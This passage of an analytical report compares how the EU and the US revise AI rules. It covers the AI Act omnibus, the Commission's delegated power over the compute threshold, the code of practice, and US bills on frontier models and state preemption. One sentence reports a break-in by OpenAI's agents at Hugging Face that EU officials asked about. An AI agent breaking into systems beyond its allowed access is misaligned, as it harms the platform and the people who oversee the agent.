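The Commission published no impact assessment, the study that normally compares options and their effects before a major proposal. It argued that the amendments were technical and left no alternatives worth comparing. Instead, it published a staff paper and cited its consultations. Three consultations in spring 2025 had drawn 718 responses, though they dealt mainly with AI adoption, cybersecurity and data. A call for evidence that autumn drew 513 more, and 106 small companies answered a separate survey.

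*AI Omnibus*, by the civil society law centre ECNL, objects that the Commission invited mainly companies to its "reality check" meetings and had not yet set up the Advisory Forum that the AI Act provides for such consultation. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* says that more than 133 organisations and experts had urged the Commission not to reopen the Act.

The claim that the amendments were technical is weak. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) points out that the Commission could at least have compared the delay with the existing timetable and assessed its effect on people exposed to high-risk systems. Instead, the Commission focused on savings. It estimated that ending the registration duty would save companies €148,500 a year in total, but did not estimate how losing the public record would affect regulators and the public.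 The Centre also sees a legal risk, because the EU's Court of Justice requires legislators to have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate, even when it does not require a formal impact assessment.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was more critical of some of the Commission's other urgent proposals. The *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), dated 23 June, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The sustainability proposal was the first of the omnibus packages, and the Commission had given its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on it. The inquiry did not cover the AI omnibus.

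The Commission replied that it needs freedom to act quickly, but promised to record and explain its exceptions. In April 2026 it listed the circumstances that can make a proposal urgent, including legal deadlines and "political context". The AI omnibus would probably have qualified as urgent because of the August date. The European Ombudsman considered "political context" too vague and warned that urgent law-making could become the EU's normal method.

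Skipping the impact assessment probably did little to shorten the 247 days, because the Commission would have done that work before the proposal. The omnibus did not bypass any veto player, since the same institutions that passed the Act in 2024 had to approve the change. Its input legitimacy was therefore much the same, but its throughput legitimacy was lower because fewer people had a chance to examine the evidence. The machinery change and the bans got even less of this scrutiny because they were added after the Commission's consultations had ended.

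### Objections to the content

Critics disagree about whether the omnibus went too far or not far enough. EDRi argues that it weakened protections before anyone had tried them, and that industry will now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to change it. The delay may also have lasting effects, because systems already on the market when the rules start are largely exempt until their designs change significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to sell early, and it matters most for systems whose designs seldom change.

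Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the amendment from the opposite direction, believing that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they only give the EU more time. This is largely right for stand-alone systems, since most of their core requirements will be the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. It is less accurate for machinery, which the amendment removed from the Act's main high-risk rules, and it leaves out the bans. The standards bodies also needed more time, though an extension helps only if they use it.

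The European Commission defends the amendment in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) on the grounds that businesses will find the Act easier to apply while the public keeps its benefits. The legislators also presented their speed as an achievement. GRIP's *EU co-legislators reach provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* quotes a statement that "politics can move just as quickly". But companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money on a timetable the EU then abandoned, so they have less reason to prepare early for December 2027.

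### The same route for the compute threshold

The omnibus left the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models unchanged. The Act lets the Commission change this particular threshold itself by delegated act. Changing it through another omnibus would require the Commission to propose a new number, and a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council to accept it. That would probably take more than eight months, because the negotiators would have no deadline like 2 August 2026.

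## The European Commission's power to update the AI Act by delegated act

The Commission's quicker route to a new threshold comes from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article lets Parliament and the Council authorise the Commission to amend or supplement the "non-essential elements" of a law through delegated acts. A delegated act becomes binding unless Parliament or the Council objects in time, so it can change a rule without any action from them, whereas a proposed law needs their approval.

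### How a delegated act becomes law

Article 97 of the AI Act sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts chosen by each member state, who advise on the draft but do not vote on it. Parliament and the Council must receive every document at the same time as these experts and can send their own staff to the experts' meetings. The Commission normally also puts the draft online for four weeks of public comment. It then adopts the final text and notifies Parliament and the Council.

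From that day Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner, perhaps within weeks. A new threshold that the Commission notified on 1 February 2027 could otherwise become law in May, or in August after an extension. Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject the text, not amend it, so nobody could delay a change to one number by demanding another change, as happened with machinery in the omnibus.

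Parliament and the Council can each veto a delegated act, but it is harder to block than a law because its opponents have to find the votes to stop it. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so abstentions and absences help the Commission. The Council can object only if at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote to do so. A delegated act can therefore survive the opposition of 19 governments, while an ordinary amendment fails if 13 withhold their support.

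The Commission's power over the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the period ends, or by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke the power at any time, by the same majorities as for an objection. Revocation prevents new delegated acts but does not affect those already in force.

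### What the Commission may change

The treaty reserves the essential elements of a law to the legislators. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. The AI Act specifies, article by article, which parts the Commission may amend by delegated act.

| Part of the AI Act | How it can change |
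|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Ordinary legislative procedure only |
| The eight areas of high-risk use, such as education and employment (Annex III) | Ordinary legislative procedure only |
| The specific uses listed within each area | Delegated act |
| The compute threshold (Article 51) and the criteria for designating models one by one (Annex XIII) | Delegated act |
| The documents that companies must keep or share (Annexes IV, XI and XII) | Delegated act |
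| The list of AI types that certification bodies can apply to assess (Annex XIV) | Delegated act, since July 2026 |

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. It could add a new kind of software for managing workers, for example, because employment is one of those areas. AI companions, the chatbots people use as friends or partners, probably fit none of the eight, so adding them as a group would take a new law. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided the overall level of protection does not fall.

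Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether the high-risk list in Annex III and the bans need changing, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider whether Annex III needs new areas. The annual review does not cover the compute threshold, so the Act does not require the Commission to review the threshold before the general evaluation due in August 2029.

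The 2026 amendment gave the Commission three more delegated powers, two of them with deadlines. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that exempt products from parts of the AI Act where the products' own safety laws already protect people equally well. Leaving this disputed overlap to the Commission probably made the 7 May deal easier to reach. The Commission must also use delegated acts to add requirements to the machinery law by August 2028, and Parliament and the Council will have only two months, extendable by two, to object to them. The third power, in Article 30(2), covers the list for certification bodies.

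The amendment also removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts, which a committee of member states votes on. Two had let the Commission formally approve codes of practice for general-purpose models (Article 56(6)) and for labelling AI-generated content (Article 50(7)). The third, in Article 72(3), concerned a compulsory template for companies' plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. The European Union's stated reason was that binding uniform conditions should exist only where strictly necessary.

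### How the EU has used delegated acts elsewhere

The Lisbon Treaty created delegated acts in 2009. The Commission has since adopted well over a thousand, in recent years a little over a hundred a year, and Parliament and the Council have probably blocked at most 1 or 2% of them. In September 2016 Parliament rejected, by 602 votes to 4, rules on the information sheets that banks give to small investors, because members thought the sheets would be misleading. The EU then postponed the underlying law by a year. In July 2019 the Council blocked an act on the technology cars use to warn each other of hazards. The act favoured a form of Wi-Fi, but several governments wanted to leave room for mobile networks.

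Such a low rate probably reflects both legislators letting acts pass with little scrutiny and the Commission dropping acts they would reject. The Commission consults the governments' experts before it adopts an act, and it has little reason to adopt one that it expects the legislators to reject. As with the Swiss health bills, the number of vetoes therefore understates the influence of the veto threat.

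The formal stage is short, as most laws give the legislators two months to object, extendable by two more. Preparation can take years, as it did for a delegated act on the cybersecurity of radio equipment.

Some requirements in the EU's 2014 Radio Equipment Directive apply only once the Commission activates them for a class of devices. Three of them concern cybersecurity and require devices to avoid harming the network, protect personal data and guard against fraud. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council showed that strangers could connect to certain internet-linked dolls and talk to the children playing with them, and Germany banned one of the dolls two months later. The Commission did not adopt a delegated act activating the three requirements until 29 October 2021, more than seven years after the directive. Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected, and the act appeared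 in the Official Journal 75 days later. It gave manufacturers of wireless toys, baby monitors, smartwatches and other connected devices until 1 August 2024 to comply.

CEN and CENELEC, which are now late with the AI Act's standards, were also late with these. In July 2023 the Commission adopted a second delegated act, which moved the date to 1 August 2025 and was published in the Official Journal by the end of October. The standards were ready in 2024, and the Commission recognised them, with some restrictions, in January 2025.

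The postponement of the radio equipment rules had the same cause as the AI Act's, but it took about three months from adoption to publication, while the omnibus took eight from proposal to publication. The radio equipment postponement was faster because the start date was set in a delegated act, which the Commission could change with another one. The AI Act's start dates are set in Article 113 of the law itself, which the Commission has no power to amend.

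### The 10²⁵ threshold

In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the Commission then expected to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

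A provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

The number of models above the threshold has grown fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that probably used less but that it could not rule out. The list stops with releases from mid-2025, so the total at the end of 2026 must be higher. The largest model with an estimate, xAI's Grok-3, used about 46 times the threshold. These figures are rough because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI inferred some of them from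 benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at an estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission should eventually have better information, since AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would help only for a while. Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It concluded that regulators who use a training compute threshold must either cope with many models or raise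 the threshold over time.

Governments began asking for a change before the rules for general-purpose models applied. In a paper dated 20 January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, MLex). Lobbyists for some companies wanted 10²⁶. By July, Germany was also pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision, together with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the AI Board, which represents the member states, on 18 September 2025, and preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification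 of digital law, which became the omnibus.

But no delegated act followed. In early February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an MLex report. An act on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models came first, and the criteria for systemic risk had lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

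The official consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, dated 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began six days later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists a review of technological developments, national experience with testing schemes and the election of future chairs among the business of the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, but not a new threshold. No delegated act changing the number appears to have reached Parliament and the Council by then.

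By the common test, therefore, a revision is quick once it starts, but the wait for it to start is long. Only the commissioners would have to agree on a new number, which would normally become law three to seven months after they adopted it, unless the Parliament or the Council voted to object. But 22 months after France's request, no revision had formally started. If training runs kept growing at their 2010 to 2024 pace, the largest ones grew 13- to 19-fold in that time.

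### Why the Commission has not used the power

Article 51(3) says that the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, which Pinsent Masons reads as a statutory duty. But the duty applies only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission decides when that is. Parliament and the Council can block an update but cannot adopt one. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) describes evidence flowing from companies, through bodies such as the AI Board, the Advisory Forum and the scientific panel, to the Commission, which it treats as the only actor with the legal power to adapt the rules. In veto-player terms, the Commission has an absolute veto over delegated acts because none can be adopted unless it acts first.

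The Commission has had reasons to wait. Any new threshold will please some governments and companies and alarm others. France and Germany wanted a higher one in 2025. By November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Uuk also reports an open letter in which civil society groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on powerful models. Exempting dozens of models then would probably have looked like a retreat, even if most of them were harmless.

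If compute is becoming a worse guide to what models can do, raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would correct the number of models covered but would not make compute a better measure. The Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators, but someone has to choose them and show that they track danger. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published six reports relevant to how the Act regulates general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. Writing about the Act's instruments in general, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn that fixing them too early can cut short the learning that good rules depend on.

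The Commission is also short of staff. Days before enforcement began, the evaluation unit of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, had 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The people best qualified to set a new threshold are probably the ones who must now check whether companies obey the old rules. The scientific panel did not meet in person until its second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office have adequate resources, but made it subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

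A badly set threshold is easier to tolerate because models can be handled individually. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold can contest its classification, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. This works for a few models a year. With a hundred or more above the threshold, individual reviews would take up much of the AI Office's time, and the argument for changing the threshold would be stronger.

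Companies also value a stable threshold, and Bertuzzi described the threshold as an early test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. Without new legislation, the Commission could commit to fixed review dates and a limit on the size of each change, though it could also abandon those commitments.

### The code of practice

The EU can specify how companies comply with the Act, though not which companies must, without an objection period. The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, and a code of practice translates them into specific measures. Independent experts wrote the code, published in July 2025, with input from the model providers, the newspaper Dawn reported. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

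To revise the code, the AI Office has to bring the experts and companies together again. The Commission then assesses whether the new version covers the Act's obligations, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Since the 2026 amendment, no committee of member states can vote on it. A single safety measure could in principle change within weeks, but the first version took more than nine months from the opening meeting in September 2024 to publication, and it was two months late. The omnibus took less time from proposal to publication. Drafting by consensus has no formal veto players, but a measure that the main developers refuse to sign is worth little, so in practice they have some power to block it.

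The code has little legal force. A company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that has not signed must show compliance in some other way. The European Union noted in the 2026 amendment that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, the legal advantage that a harmonised standard gives. Before the amendment, the Commission could have approved the code by implementing act and given it general validity throughout the EU. Now it can only assess the code, though it can still impose common rules by implementing act if it finds the code inadequate. The duties the code covers are binding, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

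Guidelines are even easier to change, and they can affect who the Act covers. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on general-purpose models, with an annex on counting training compute. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission set this threshold without a vote in Parliament or the Council and can change it the same way. Companies can challenge the Commission's interpretation because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but few will want to bring the first case.

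### Who controls the Commission

Critics of delegated acts argue that they let officials settle political questions with too little democratic control. One well-known dispute began in 2022, when the Commission used a delegated act to add some gas and nuclear power projects to the EU's list of sustainable investments. Opponents considered this a major political choice. An objection in Parliament failed that July, with 278 votes in favour, 328 against and 33 abstentions, when 353 votes in favour were needed. Austria then challenged the act in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in September 2025.

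The critics have a point about the burden of action. Members of Parliament who lack the time or expertise to study a technical text in effect approve it, and they cannot amend a text that is mostly good. Because the Council needs 20 governments to object, the Commission can pass a change that most governments dislike. Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁷ by delegated act, for example, would release most of the models on Epoch AI's list from the strictest duties, which for their developers would have the same effect as repealing those duties.

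Defenders reply that Parliament and the Council chose to delegate, set the limits and kept a veto that either can use alone. They can also withdraw the power. The rejections of 2016 and 2019 show that the veto works when enough members or governments care. Outsiders would find an argument over one number easier to follow than a 43-point omnibus negotiated in closed trilogues. A delegated act can take effect without a vote by elected members, but it may have more throughput legitimacy than the omnibus if the Commission publishes a draft with reasons and takes the comments seriously.

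The reply is convincing for updates that the Commission makes, but the veto cannot force it to make one, and governments have had to go to court when it failed to act. An EU law on biocides, chemicals that kill pests and germs, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 setting criteria for identifying substances that disrupt human hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued in 2014 with the support of Parliament and the Council. The General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had broken the law, and the Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. Unlike the biocides law, Article 51 sets no deadline, so a government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to persuade the judges that an update had become necessary.

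## The US Congress and its unfinished AI safety bills

Congress has never passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI models, so US federal law has no compute threshold like the EU's, which officials there could change but have not. Members proposed several such laws in 2025 and 2026, but none had become law by early December 2026. Some of the bills are still useful for studying revision because they set out who could change their definitions later.

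### The path of a bill

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to one or more committees. Most bills never leave committee. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill of 2026, went to two House committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed it there in September.

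The House usually decides by simple majority, under terms of debate that its Rules Committee proposes. For bills with wide support, leaders can use a faster procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires two-thirds of the votes.

The Senate has no general limit on debate, so opponents can keep a bill from reaching a vote unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The Senate can avoid the 60-vote requirement by passing a bill by unanimous consent, or by passing certain budget bills by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. A reconciliation bill may not contain provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

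Both chambers must then pass the same text, which they settle in a conference committee or by sending amendments back and forth. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. All of this must happen within one two-year Congress, because unfinished bills expire when it ends.

### Krehbiel's pivotal voters

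In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, who later worked with Callander on drift, explained gridlock by identifying the members whose votes decide the outcome at each stage. He called them pivots. His model treats Congress as a single chamber and leaves out parties.

Suppose that 100 senators are spaced evenly along the earlier scale of strictness, so that senator 1 wants an AI rule at 0.1, senator 34 wants 3.4 and senator 100 wants 10. The president wants 2, and the current rule is at 4. Fifty-five senators would prefer a rule at 5, but they need 60 votes. The sixtieth vote belongs to senator 41, who wants 4.1 and accepts nothing above 4.2. The president would veto even that small increase. An override takes 67 votes, including that of senator 34, who already finds a rule at 4 too strict, so the rule stays at 4.

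Senators who want a looser rule face a similar obstacle. They need the votes of senators 1 to 60, and senator 60 wants a rule at 6. Congress therefore cannot change any rule between 3.4 and 6, a range Krehbiel called the gridlock interval.

Suppose drift lowers the rule from 4 to 1. Senator 34 accepts anything between 1 and 5.8, so Congress could pass a rule at 5 over the president's veto. In the earlier example with four veto players, the most lenient player limited how far a correction could go. Here Congress can outvote the most lenient senators and override the president, so a large drift can lead to a rule stricter than the original.

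The model seems to predict that Congress would already have acted, since having no federal safety law looks like having a rule near 0. One explanation is that state laws have raised the real status quo. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on advanced models, and a developer that sells nationwide has to take account of them. If members of Congress judge that these laws put the country at about 4, Krehbiel would expect gridlock.

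Bills can also stall in committee. The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued that the majority party's main power is to keep bills off the floor when most of its own members oppose them. Their account fits the AI safety bills of 2025 and 2026 better than the filibuster does, because none of those bills got far enough to need 60 votes.

### Must-pass bills and the moratorium vote

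Members who cannot pass a proposal on its own often try to attach it to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and has passed every year for more than six decades. Committee leaders negotiate the final version, and most members then vote yes or no on the whole package.

Congress has already passed one AI law as part of an annual defence act. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, was one division of the defence act for fiscal year 2021. President Trump vetoed the defence act for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The AI provisions, which had drawn little debate, became law with the rest of the act.

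Opponents of state AI laws tried a similar route in 2025 with a budget bill. In May the House passed, by 215 to 214, a reconciliation bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. To satisfy the Senate's rule on budget provisions, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

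The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz had wanted the moratorium and voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed. But the vote shows that the 60-vote rule did not block the moratorium, because reconciliation needed only a simple majority and supporters could not get one.

Republican leaders then considered putting a block on state AI laws into the defence act that Congress passed in December 2025. They dropped it, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said that the two sides were "kind of dug in". A must-pass bill can carry a provision that few people care about, but if many members would vote against the whole bill over it, the bill's managers have a strong reason to remove it. Trump later challenged state laws by executive order, which did not need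 Congress's consent.

### The draft Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combined safety rules with a limit on state laws in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI (2026), a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos were one reason she joined the effort.

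The draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, if their developers had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed independent organisations to check it every six months. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

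Only Congress could have changed the 10²⁶ threshold. From January 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would have sent Congress yearly recommendations for updating the definitions, but Congress would have had to pass a new law to adopt them. The Commerce Secretary could have issued regulations on details, such as when a modified model needs a new report, but this power would have ended after three years.

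The main safety rules and the limit on state laws would also have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Large developers would have had a year to publish their plans, so the plans would have been compulsory for only about two years. If training runs kept growing at their 2010 to 2024 pace, the largest would have become 64 to 125 times as large over the three years, while the threshold stayed the same.

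The draft ran to 269 pages and also covered job training, fraud, research and cybersecurity. A bill this broad gives more committees a claim to review it and more groups a reason to object. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee or through the House. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that some companies opposed it, as did leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI, which published a statement calling it inadequate.

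### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and four other members turned the part on advanced models into a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. It keeps the 10²⁶ compute threshold. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that threshold, as well as the revenue and spending thresholds, by notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and answers public comments before it decides.

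The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no power to lower the bill's thresholds. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring those models under the law. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold and can also designate a single model below it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 90 days at a time, but only if the model is already above the threshold.

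According to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, the Under Secretary would also have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change could take effect no earlier than 180 days after publication. With a 60-day comment period, a new threshold would apply at least eight months after it was proposed, plus any time officials took to review the comments.

The bill relies less on the compute threshold than the EU does. All developers of models above 10²⁶ would have to publish a report on each new model, but the heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need annual audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation. As training runs grow, many more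 models will cross 10²⁶, but the number of companies with the heavier duties should grow more slowly.

Thune and Cruz have meanwhile been negotiating a separate Senate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. To concentrate on child safety, Cruz had cancelled a markup planned before the August recess, which shows how much a chair's priorities can matter.

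| Proposal | Models covered | Who could change the threshold | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations and developer revenue above $50 million | Congress, after yearly recommendations from an official | Displaces laws on developing AI models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | An Under Secretary could raise it; Congress would have to lower it | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI |
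| Senate draft, September 2026 | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Unknown, as the negotiators had published no text | Would override state AI laws |

The Senate negotiators proposed covering models by capability. Whoever decides which capabilities count would then have much of the power that the House bill gives the Under Secretary over the threshold.

### Why preemption is the sticking point

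Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law by setting either a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum and lets states require more, while a ceiling stops them from going further. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Supporters of a ceiling argue that developers should not have to follow many different sets of state rules. Each state may define a covered model, an incident or an audit differently, so a company needs lawyers to compare the definitions and may have to file several reports about the same event. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out the proponents' case that one national baseline would reduce this fragmentation and support innovation. Because training a separate model for each state would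 make no sense, a company may follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, and California's legislators can end up setting policy for people in Ohio who never voted for them.

The cost is real, but its size depends on which companies the rules cover. The developers with the heaviest duties under the FRONTIER Act spend billions of dollars on AI, so a second incident report is a small expense for them. A company can also meet both a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours. The argument is stronger for smaller developers, and for cases where obeying one law means breaking another.

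Opponents of a ceiling doubt that Congress will keep the federal rules up to date. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that state lawmakers had protected the public while Congress stalled. A state legislature can pass an AI law on its own and amend it if it proves too weak. Under a ceiling, the same amendment would need the support of House and Senate committees, 60 senators and the president. A weak threshold might then stay in force for years, with the states unable to make up for it.

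The Great American AI Act had a severe form of this problem. Its federal safety rules covered only models above 10²⁶ operations, but it would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of any AI model, so states could not have filled the gap for smaller models. Roll Call reports that the draft would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft's only provision on this subject was a pilot programme to design a template for documenting models.

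The sponsors had included some safeguards. States could still have applied general laws, such as those on fraud, and regulated how people use AI. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules. Any ceiling would also have expired after three years without a new vote, though three years is a long time in AI. The FRONTIER Act replaced the general ban on state laws about model development with a narrower one, limited to the subjects the bill regulates, but its official summary gives no end date. Courts would probably have to decide whether a state could still impose safety duties on models just below the federal threshold.

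The Institute for Law & AI favours narrower preemption together with stronger federal powers. This would answer much of Carson's objection, because an agency could tighten the rules without waiting for Congress. But companies and legislators who want preemption mainly to have fewer rules would be less likely to support it.

Both sides are therefore bargaining over how strict the federal rules should be and how much state law they should replace. Many Republicans would accept federal safety rules only if they preempt state law, and many Democrats would agree to that only if the rules are strong. A compromise can lose votes on both sides. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, while the Democratic commission thought the June draft too weak.

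### A technology law that passed

Congress can act quickly when few members object. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Senators Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the first version of the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December, but the House did not vote before the Congress ended, so the bill died. The senators reintroduced it on 16 January 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 February, the House passed it by 409 to 2 on 28 April under suspension of the rules, and Trump signed it on 19 May. The second attempt took 123 days, about half the time the EU's omnibus took. Platforms then had a year to set up their removal systems.

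Several things helped the bill pass. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude images of them spoke publicly, and it was hard for any member to defend the practice. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, which made a veto very unlikely. Meta, Google and other large companies supported it. Its sponsors came from both parties, and Cruz had become chair of the responsible Senate committee. The law created no new agency, since the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules, and it avoided a fight over state laws by leaving state bans on such images in place.

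Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people could misuse removal requests to censor lawful images, and that platforms would delete material without checking. These objections changed few votes. Congress is less likely to find the flaws in a bill that passes this easily, because hardly anyone argues against it.

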